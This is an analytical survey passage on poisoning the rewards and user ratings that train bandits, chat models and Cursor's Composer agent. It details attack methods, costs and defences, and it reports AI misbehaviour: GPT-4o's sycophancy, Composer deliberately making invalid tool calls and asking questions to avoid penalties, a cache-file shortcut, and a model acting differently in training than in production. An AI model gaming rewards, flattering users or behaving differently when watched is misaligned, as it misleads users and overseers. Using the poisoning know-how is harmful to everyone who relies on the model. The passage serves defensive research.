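| Dish | Spiciness | Portion | True rating | Estimated rating if α = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, neutral | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large, spicy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Large, mild | −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

An attacker wants the system to recommend the small dish almost every time. Altering that dish's ratings would mean changing a rating in almost every round, so an attack that keeps the total alteration small has to leave them alone. The system soon learns from these unaltered ratings that β is 1.

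If the menu has only the small dish and the large spicy one, the attack takes little effort. The attacker alters ratings of the spicy dish so that customers seem to dislike spice (α = −2), and its estimated rating falls to 0, below the small dish's 1. But if the menu also has the large mild dish, the same change raises that dish's estimate to 4. The estimates for the large spicy and mild dishes are 2 + α and 2 − α, which always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more and the small dish can never come first.

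*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action and the probabilities of moving to each next state. It is linear if the rewards and these probabilities depend linearly on a set of features. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy π†.

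To find out whether the attack is cheap, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for altered rewards that make ε as large as possible while satisfying

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q(s, a)

for every state s that the target policy visits and every other action a. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect, with the altered rewards, if it takes action a in state s and then follows the target policy. The rewards for the target policy's own actions have to stay unchanged, and there is a limit on the size of the altered rewards. If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly every episode, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise the cost grows at least in proportion, even against a standard learner without any special defence.

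The way an agent moves between states can also make an attack impossible. Suppose a delivery robot's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, even after an attacker alters them. The robot earns 0.5 for taking the side street and then 0.2 for delivering at the back door. The main road leads to the front door, where a delivery earns 1. The attacker wants the robot to take the side street and deliver wherever it arrives.

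If the side street always leads to the back door, the attacker rarely has to alter a reward. The robot earns 0.7 that way, and the attacker can reduce the rewards for the main road and the front door to 0, which changes what the robot receives only on the rare occasions when it tries them. Now suppose one trip in ten along the side street ends at the front door. The target policy then includes deliveries there, so lowering their reward would mean altering rewards on a tenth of all trips. If the attacker leaves that reward alone, the main road is worth at least 1, while the side street is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.78. The largest possible ε is therefore −0.22, and the attacker can no longer succeed by altering rewards only rarely.

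*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that when rewards are bounded, there are some policies that an attacker cannot teach the agent by changing only its rewards. An attacker who can also change the agent's actions can succeed, and the number of actions changed grows roughly as √T.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on simulated control tasks, such as making a legged robot run. Since these tasks aren't linear, they first trained a neural network to approximate each one as a linear process. Different training runs gave different approximations, and the test classed some as vulnerable and others as robust. In the three main tasks, the attack produced the target behaviour in 97–100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88–93% of the robust ones.

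The test is therefore a good predictor, but roughly one in ten of the versions it classed as robust still fell to the attack. The same task could also come out as vulnerable or robust, depending on which features the network had learned. Small errors in those features often reversed the test's result, so a developer would need to know them accurately before relying on the test.

Developers can sometimes choose rewards that make attacks harder. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends large differences between the rewards of good and bad actions. If an attacker can change each reward by at most 0.1, an action that is really 0.3 better than another will still look at least 0.1 better on average, however long the attack lasts.

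### Defending against an attacker who adapts

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) considers an attacker who has an unlimited budget, sees the true rewards and learns from the defender's past behaviour. In each round, the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards needed for the target policy to look best by some margin. The defender sees only the altered rewards and has to choose a policy.

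A defender who knew the margin could work out all the true rewards the attacker might have started from, then choose the policy with the best worst-case result. Since the margin is unknown, Nika and colleagues treat each possible margin as an option in a bandit problem. The defender picks one at random and sees how well the resulting policy scores on the true rewards. In later rounds, it is more likely to pick margins that have scored well. Assuming a very large margin doesn't work well, because overestimating the attack also worsens the policy.

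The regret over T rounds, compared with always using the best single margin, grows like √(T·D·ln D), where D is the number of margins. Ignoring constants, the regret with 20 margins is about 770 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.08 per round, and falls below 0.01 per round after a million rounds.

Nika and colleagues tested the method on a small navigation task with nine states and two actions in each, which gives 512 possible policies. With no defence, or with an assumed margin fixed at 0.5, losses grew steadily for 10,000 rounds. Choosing among 20 margins soon brought the losses under control, while a learner that ignored the altered rewards and chose directly among the 512 policies improved only much later.

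The defence depends on two demanding assumptions. First, the defender must know the form of the attack. If the attacker can switch between two forms and the defender can't tell which is in use, the regret can grow in proportion to T. Second, the defender must receive a true score after every round. Rangi and colleagues' learner could work with about 1,400 true rewards in a million rounds, although its problem was much simpler.

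### Rewards for language agents

Language agents fit these models poorly. A thumbs-up has only two values, but scores from a reward model and rewards that a company infers from developers' reactions to code have no natural range. Without a limit on rewards, one extreme reward can outweigh many honest ones. The agent's developer can cap extreme scores, but this also removes some of the difference between good answers and exceptionally good ones.

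Bandit algorithms also need a fixed set of options that they can keep testing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten items each. No system can test them all, and a regret bound of KC is useless when K is that large. A language model instead generalises from one answer to similar ones. As with the dishes, this might make some attacks impossible, but the features that determine which attacks are impossible change as the model trains.

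The corruption C is also hard to measure, because it depends on how far each reward is from the honest one, and a question of taste may have no single honest reward. Changes in honest users' opinions also count as corruption. If users' average rating of one kind of answer falls by 0.1 halfway through a million rounds, C rises by 50,000 without any attack.

Even an accurate bound on regret wouldn't rule out a backdoor. If an agent did something harmful in 100 tasks out of a million, and each reward lay between 0 and 1, those tasks would add at most 100 to its regret. UCB's ordinary experiments could add about as much, since 1,000 trials of an option whose average reward is 0.1 below the best option's also add 100.

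## Chat models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Training a chat model on users' ratings changes weights that all its answers depend on, so a thumbs-up for one answer can also change the model's answers to questions nobody has rated. Everyone who uses the next release gets the changed model.

### From ratings to an update

Companies first trained chat models on the judgements of paid workers, who compared two answers to the same question. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company trains a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

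Users' ratings can replace some of the workers' comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped reactions that users can add to its chatbot's messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. The chat model then wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. In a live test, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them.

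Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Because honest users rate so rarely, someone who rates every answer has a lot of influence. An attacker who gives 500 hearts supplies as many as ordinary users give to 500,000 messages.

Other methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves, by minimising

−log σ(β[r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)]), where r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

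Here x is the question, y₊ the answer people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before the training. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than in the frozen copy, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that copy. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer instead of a pair.

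### What one user can teach a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; later expanded for an ICLR 2026 workshop) tested how much users can influence a model by rating what it writes. The attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the questions and the ratings, but can't write the answers, edit the training data or see the weights.

The attack relies on variation in the model's answers. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives its normal answer and sometimes the attacker's target answer, then rates the target answer up and the normal one down. If the target answer has probability p and each rating counts as +1 or −1, the average push towards it in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is proportional to 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely, but only 0.02 when the target answer appears once in 100 times. If the model never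 gives the target answer, the attacker cannot reward it.

What the model learns from the attacker's requests carries over to ordinary questions about the subject because it uses many of the same weights for both. The attack worked better when the requests resembled those questions.

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated the ratings and trained the models themselves, mostly with KTO. In the standard test, 200 of 2,000 ratings were the attacker's and the rest came from a public dataset. The table shows how often the trained model chose or wrote the attacker's version.

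| What the attacker taught | Attacker's ratings | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 81% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Free answer | 60% |
| False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Free answer | 16% |

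Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. A model that guessed would choose each answer half the time, so a rate of 51% may mean that it had become unsure rather than convinced. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so it had not got worse at everything, and an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

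The false facts mostly failed to appear in the free answers, which are a better guide to what users would see. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, the model went back to what it had learned before the attack. Even 5,000 had a weak effect, and a poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives even lower figures, 11% for the imaginary animal and 8% for the news. Insecure code was much easier to teach. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows. If so, ratings threaten an agent's habits more than its knowledge.

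In another test, the attacker could write the answers as well as rate them. With 200 examples, the model gave the false fact in 93% of free-form answers. When the attacker could only rate answers, 2,000 ratings weren't enough, so not letting users write the answers is a substantial defence in itself. However, it also prevents honest users from teaching the model by writing a correction.

Hillel and colleagues repeated the standard test with DPO and concluded that it is vulnerable too, although the attacker's version appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form answers, far less than with KTO. This doesn't make DPO safe in general. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), an attacker who supplied 10% of the comparisons, including the text of the answers, taught two models to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all of those comparisons, while the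 models' scores on an ordinary benchmark improved.

*LLM Hypnosis* tests no defence, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication. At the invented retailer's prices, 200 ratings would cost $4.40.

### Poisoning the questions or the labels

An attacker may not need to give false ratings. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, studied malicious users who supply only prompts. They designed the prompts so that the reward model would give toxic answers high scores. When these prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model was up to twice as toxic as normal whenever a particular word appeared.

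In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious paid worker who chooses both the prompt and the label. Such a worker can poison the reward model.

An attacker who can change only the labels has a harder task. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that a comparison records only which answer is better, so it affects the trained model less directly than a numerical reward does. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a model towards a chosen behaviour by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels. It adds that earlier robust methods for training on a fixed dataset were designed to handle random mistakes, not an attacker with a target.

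### Why a larger crowd may not help

A large majority of honest ratings may not cancel out a small number of false ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a model trained on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The poisoned documents taught a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a chosen cue appeared. Using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while using 100 did not.

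For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. At that share, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, which is closer to learning from ratings. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

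This fits the earlier observation that honest conversations about cooking do little to correct a lie about repair firms. Clean documents rarely contain the attacker's cue, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. The result also doesn't contradict the limit that Kearns and Li proved for an attacker's share of the data, because that limit concerns a learner's overall error, which hardly changes when few people trigger the backdoor.

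Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree. In *PoisonBench*, they found that the effect of poisoned comparisons on 22 models depended on what share of the data was poisoned. But if the dataset stays the same size, a larger share also means a larger number of poisoned comparisons. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of this stage of training didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data to separate the two.

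Doubling the number of honest ratings doubles the cost of an attack if attackers need a fixed share of ratings, but doesn't change the cost if they need a fixed number. With a fixed number, the invented retailer can discard honest ratings without making the attack cheaper, but growing to ten million ratings doesn't make it more expensive either. The retailer then has to make each accepted rating more expensive.

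The number 250 doesn't apply to ratings, however. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and from narrow backdoors, such as those that make a model write gibberish or switch language. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training, and one of them gradually weakened as training continued on clean data. More complicated behaviour may also require more examples.

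### When clean data strengthen the poison

Dilution can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model told to answer in German, in response to prompts that all contained a certain name. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, with prompts that didn't contain the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

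They explain this with a simple regression, which can be written as

trait = a·task + b·cue

where the trait is answering in German, the task is writing lists and the cue is the name. In the poisoned examples, task and cue are both always 1, so the data determine only the sum a + b, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. The clean examples have the same task but neither the cue nor the trait. They push a towards 0, which leaves b to explain the German. Someone who later mentions the name while asking about something else then gets an answer in German.

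The same thing happened with a harmful trait. In the poisoned examples, a special instruction asked a model to game the way its work was scored, and the model did so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate was 15.7%.

The experiments used small models and an attacker who chose the training answers, so they don't show that ratings would have this effect. But they do suggest that training on a suspicious batch alone is an unreliable way to test it, because the batch could appear harmless and still create a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the training data.

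### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also make a deployed model behave worse when nobody is attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

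OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. But Meta saw a similar effect when it trained a model on heart reactions. The model learned to end conversations with repetitive, affectionate goodbyes.

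Filtering out dishonest raters would not have prevented either problem, because the ratings were presumably sincere. Honest raters' preference for agreement could even help an attacker who wants a chatbot to agree with dangerous plans, just as drifting honest traffic can help someone attacking an anomaly detector.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training.

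OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A backdoor would have been harder to notice, because most users would never have triggered it.

### Letting the operator choose what people rate

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on the attacker choosing the prompt. If a company accepted ratings only on prompts it had chosen, the attacker would have to wait for the model to make the desired mistake on its own. If the model makes that mistake in 1 of every 100 answers, the attacker needs about 20,000 conversations to see it 200 times. An attacker who can word the prompts so that half the answers contain the mistake needs only about 400.

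Nobody seems to have tested this on a chat model, but related evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes. The site picks two models at random and hides their names, and the visitor votes for the better answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who could recognise one model's answers with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be present. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, but the attacker needed 45,000 conversations to cast them, or about 65 per vote. The random choice of models creates this extra work for the attacker without disadvantaging honest visitors.

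A cleverer attacker can avoid most of that effort. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that votes on other models also affect the target's position, so an attacker can use nearly every conversation. A few hundred votes were enough to change the rankings in a dataset of about 1.7 million. Choosing the prompts helps only if the attacker gains little from ratings on other subjects.

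This defence greatly reduces usefulness, because the company no longer learns from the questions people really ask. As a compromise, the company could train the reward model on ratings from all conversations but have the chat model practise only on the company's prompts. Training could then reinforce a false answer only if the model wrote it during practice. If the model attempted each prompt four times and one answer in 100 was false, it would write at least one false answer for about 4% of prompts, and a corrupted reward model could still do harm in those cases.

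Some theoretical work suggests that an attacker needs a lot of false feedback to change a model's behaviour broadly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, analyses how many invented comparisons an attacker needs to teach a complete policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* cites it as proving that RLHF may require a large number. Teaching a single bad habit could take far fewer.

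### Asking unrelated people to agree

A company could also have several people rate each answer, choosing them at random so that an attacker's accounts rarely rate the same one. With one rater per answer, attackers who hold 1% of the accounts decide 1% of the ratings. With a majority vote of three raters, they need 5.9% of the accounts, about six times as many, to decide the same share. Honest people have to supply three times as many ratings for each lesson, so A/H is only about 2.

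*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method based on the median of people's preferences, which limits what anyone can gain by lying. If five people score an answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the average and the median are both 4. A sixth person who gives it 100 raises the average to 20 but the median only to 4.5. The guarantee is theoretical, and an attacker who controls more than half the raters controls the median.

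Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring agreement between people would stop the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. The closest tests of agreement on chatbot messages are the latent class analysis experiments described earlier, which concerned labels for a safety classifier. Requiring agreement would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery if unrelated people independently liked it.

Removing raters who seem unreliable can change what the model learns about contested questions. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express a real preference, so some of these changes may be improvements. But a company that filters raters to keep attackers out also decides whose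 judgements the model learns from.

### Limiting each account

Of these defences, a cap on ratings per account is the one whose added cost to an attacker is easiest to estimate. For the invented retailer, the cap and the history rule together would raise the cost of 200 ratings from $4.40 to $314, which is still cheap for someone who wants a coding assistant to write insecure code.

The evidence again comes from leaderboards. The study of voting-based leaderboards estimates that logins, rate limits and bot checks substantially increase an attacker's costs. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt at manipulation, so the estimate comes from a cost model and simulated votes. The vote-rigging study tested several defences and found that the site needed stronger ones.

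Limiting the number of conversations per account would hinder this attack more than limiting the number of votes. With a limit of 50 votes per account, the 696-vote attack would take 14 accounts. With a limit of 50 conversations, it would take 900 accounts, because most conversations don't involve the target model. But a conversation limit would also inconvenience honest people who use the service a lot, and it would do much less against an attacker who can exploit every conversation.

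Souly and colleagues found that clean training can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker who spreads the ratings over several rounds of training might lose some progress in between. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for ratings.

### Checking answers with a frozen reward model

A company can also keep a reward model that users' ratings never change, and use it to judge what the chat model learns from those ratings. Han and colleagues at Meta did something similar. They found that people rarely gave hearts to justified refusals, so training on hearts could teach the model to refuse less. Filtering the ratings barely helped, so they left the adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety reward model trained on experts' judgements.

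This worked only partly. As Meta gave hearts more weight, the model's helpfulness score fell further, and its safety score fell in both versions trained on hearts. The experiment didn't include an organised attack.

OpenAI's account suggests why the weight given to users' ratings matters. Suppose users score a flattering answer 0.9 and a candid one 0.5, while the frozen model scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, even though the frozen model's scores are the same.

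Giving the frozen model a veto would prevent users' ratings from overriding it, however many there were, but its mistakes would then block some honest ratings. If the frozen model were as accurate as the BlenderBot 3 reward model trained on data from paid workers, a company that discarded every rating that conflicted with the model's output could lose about one honest rating in nine.

DPO and KTO use a frozen copy of the model to penalise it for moving far from its earlier answers, whether or not the new ones are good. Hillel and colleagues' attacks succeeded despite this penalty. A frozen reward model, which scores how good an answer is, might have caught the insecure code if its training had covered security. It would be less likely to catch false financial news, because its training data wouldn't include later events.

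## A coding agent retrained from its users every few hours: Cursor Composer

People who chat with a model rarely rate its answers, but programmers judge a coding assistant's work whenever they keep its code, delete it or complain about it. Cursor, an AI code editor, trained its own models on these reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it did so for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours.

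### How the loop worked

Companies usually train coding agents in simulated projects. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trained Composer on its work for real users.

In each cycle, the editor recorded how programmers responded to the version of the model then in use, and Cursor turned billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then used the rewards to adjust all the model's weights and ran a set of tests to check that the updated model had not become significantly worse. If the results were good, Cursor released it and the next cycle began.

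Cursor needed this speed because its training method works best on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own actions rather than an earlier version's. Users' reactions to last week's version are a less reliable guide to how this week's should change.

Cursor measured the gains by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Honest users would have lost gains of about this size if Cursor had abandoned the loop to avoid poisoning. That is a small loss for such a drastic defence, although the gains might have grown with more cycles.

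Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

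In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Training changes the weights in the direction given by the average of

R·∇ log π(a | s)

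where s is the state of the code, a the model's suggestion, π(a | s) the probability of that suggestion and R the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights have to move to make the suggestion more likely. A negative reward reverses the direction.

Cursor could instead have trained a separate filter to hide suggestions that users would probably reject, as GitHub's Copilot reportedly did. An attacker who poisoned that filter could change which suggestions appeared but not what they contained. Cursor trained Tab itself because the model already had a rich internal representation of code, but this meant an attacker could also change the content of its suggestions.

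### Whether the loop still runs

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the price was $60 billion and that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in early December.

It is unclear whether Cursor still uses the loop. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a later version on simulated tasks but doesn't mention the loop. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), about a SpaceX model that Cursor began offering in August, doesn't mention it either. But Cursor kept the right to collect the data. On 9 September, ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, recorded terms that let Cursor train on the prompts, code and editor actions of users who turn off Privacy Mode.

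### Gaps in the reward

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in its rewards without an attacker's help. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate.

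Discarding an example doesn't directly reward anything, but the failed attempts left in the data presumably made ordinary actions less likely on hard tasks, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

A defence against poisoning could create the same kind of gap. Suppose a company discards angry reactions from new accounts because they look like an attack. If one of the agent's habits mainly annoys beginners, the company also discards the evidence it would need to correct that habit.

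The other flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. It began to ask questions instead of editing, and nothing in the reward would have stopped the trend. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken calls.

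Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. But a programmer may not notice that working code is insecure, and code that stays in the project counts as a success. Users could therefore reinforce insecure code by accident, and an attacker could do so on purpose.

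Cursor's two posts on learning from users report no malicious poisoning and don't discuss how Cursor would detect it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attack on how the agent behaves in unusual projects could easily go unnoticed.

### What dilution buys

At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour Tab cycle contains about 33 million, so an attacker would need to send about 33,000 to supply 0.1% of them. In practice fewer would be enough, because Tab doesn't show a suggestion for every request and Cursor doesn't train on data from people who use Privacy Mode. If one request in ten produced usable feedback, the attacker would need 3,300 false reactions. Privacy Mode protects users' code, but it shrinks the pool of honest feedback, and an attacker can leave it off.

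Even 33,000 requests might cost very little. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so a script typing five characters a second would make 36,000 requests in two hours from a single account. Cursor's posts don't mention a cap on each account's contribution. If Cursor counted at most 100 reactions per account in each cycle, an attacker would need 33 accounts to contribute 3,300 reactions. The cap would affect honest users little, because Cursor has plenty of data on common tasks.

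The 0.1% figure is also misleading because most of the 33 million requests have nothing to do with the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Suppose honest users accept a harmful suggestion 10% of the time. That suggestion earns an average reward of −0.15, so Tab learns not to show it. An attacker who adds n acceptances to h honest reactions raises the acceptance rate above 25% once n exceeds 0.2h. The next table applies this to a two-hour cycle, assuming that every request produces a reaction.

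| How often the suggestion appears | Honest reactions to it | False acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|
| In every request | 33 million | 6.7 million |
| Once in 1,000 requests | 33,000 | 6,700 |
| Once in 100,000 requests | 333 | 67 |
| Once in a million requests | 33 | 7 |

In the last row, the attacker supplies about 0.00002% of the data but a sixth of the reactions that matter. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to poison a model.

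The table shows which way training pushes the model, but not how fast the model changes. Seven reactions among 33 million would barely move the weights in one cycle, so an attacker would probably need many cycles. However, honest reactions to the same suggestion would push the model the other way just as weakly. As in *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker also has to wait for the model to make the suggestion.

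Honest feedback on other code may still help, because a model that learns to avoid insecure code in common programming languages might also avoid it in a rare one. Nobody has published a measurement of how much protection this gives in a training loop like Cursor's.

### Large batches and small updates

Cursor trained on large batches because users' reactions are noisy. In a large batch, a few careless or malicious reactions hardly affect the average. But a larger batch doesn't reduce an attacker's share of the reactions in a rare context, because it dilutes the honest reactions in that context just as much.

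A developer can also limit how far an update moves the model. In the simulated training described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = average of log[q(x)/p(x)]

Here q(x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an output x, p(x) is the probability under a reference version, and the average is over outputs from the model being trained. Training penalises a large divergence. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the production loop had a similar limit.

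Because this measure is an average, a drastic change in a rare context barely affects it. Suppose poisoning raises the probability of a harmful edit from 1% to 99%, but only in one context in a million. The divergence in that context is 4.5, so the average over all contexts is 0.0000045. If the model instead shifts from 50% to 51% in how often it chooses one of two equally good ways of writing code, and does so in every context, the average is 0.0002, about 44 times as much. A limit strict enough to stop the harmful change would also stop the model from learning almost anything else.

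If the reference version is always the previous release, small changes can also add up, here over about 1,750 releases a year.

### Tests before release

Cursor's evaluation gate included CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two widely used public benchmarks. CursorBench also measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with people. Since the tasks are internal, an outsider can't easily check whether a poisoned model would pass.

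These tests should catch an update that makes the agent worse at ordinary work. They are unlikely to catch a harmful habit that appears in one request in a million, because a random set of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including such a request. The operator can add tests for dangers it has thought of, such as insecure code in payment systems, but it can easily overlook others, as OpenAI did when it failed to test GPT-4o for flattery.

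A gate can also miss a gradual decline. Composer 2 scored about 61% on CursorBench. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a score like that would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. A loss of 0.2 points per release would be too small to detect by comparing each candidate with the previous version, but it would add up to nearly seven points in a week of five-hour cycles. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

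Stricter tests reject more good updates. If they rejected 5% of good updates, Cursor would lose one about every four days. That seems a small loss when the next candidate update comes only five hours later.

The tests also depend on the agent behaving the same way when people use it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. An agent with a poisoned habit that appeared only in real projects could pass any simulated test.

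Monitoring the agent's actions can catch behaviour that isn't visible in its score. During the simulated training of Composer 2.5, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found this using AI agents as monitoring tools. Similar tools could inspect suspicious edits in real projects, although the company would have to read its customers' code.

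### Staged release, rollback and delay

In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small fraction of users and watches for problems. Cursor could do this, as its comparison of Composer versions shows, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether every new version was released this way.

For Tab, 1% of users would make about 333,000 requests in two hours. If each produced a reaction, that would be more than enough to detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 30% to 29%. But a harmful suggestion that appears once in a million requests would have only a 28% chance of appearing, and someone would still have to notice it. The trial also relies on users' reactions, so an attacker with accounts in the trial group could make a bad version look better. A two-hour trial would roughly double Tab's cycle but lengthen Composer's by only 40%.

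If a poisoned version does get through, the operator can restore an earlier one. Storage is not much of an obstacle. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight each saved version takes up about a terabyte, and a week of releases takes up about 34 terabytes.

However, rolling back a week would discard what the model had learned from honest users over about 34 updates. Cursor could remove the attacker's data and retrain on the rest, but the withdrawn versions would have generated the remaining data, so the training would no longer be on-policy. Rollback also would not remove any harmful code that programmers had already accepted into their projects.

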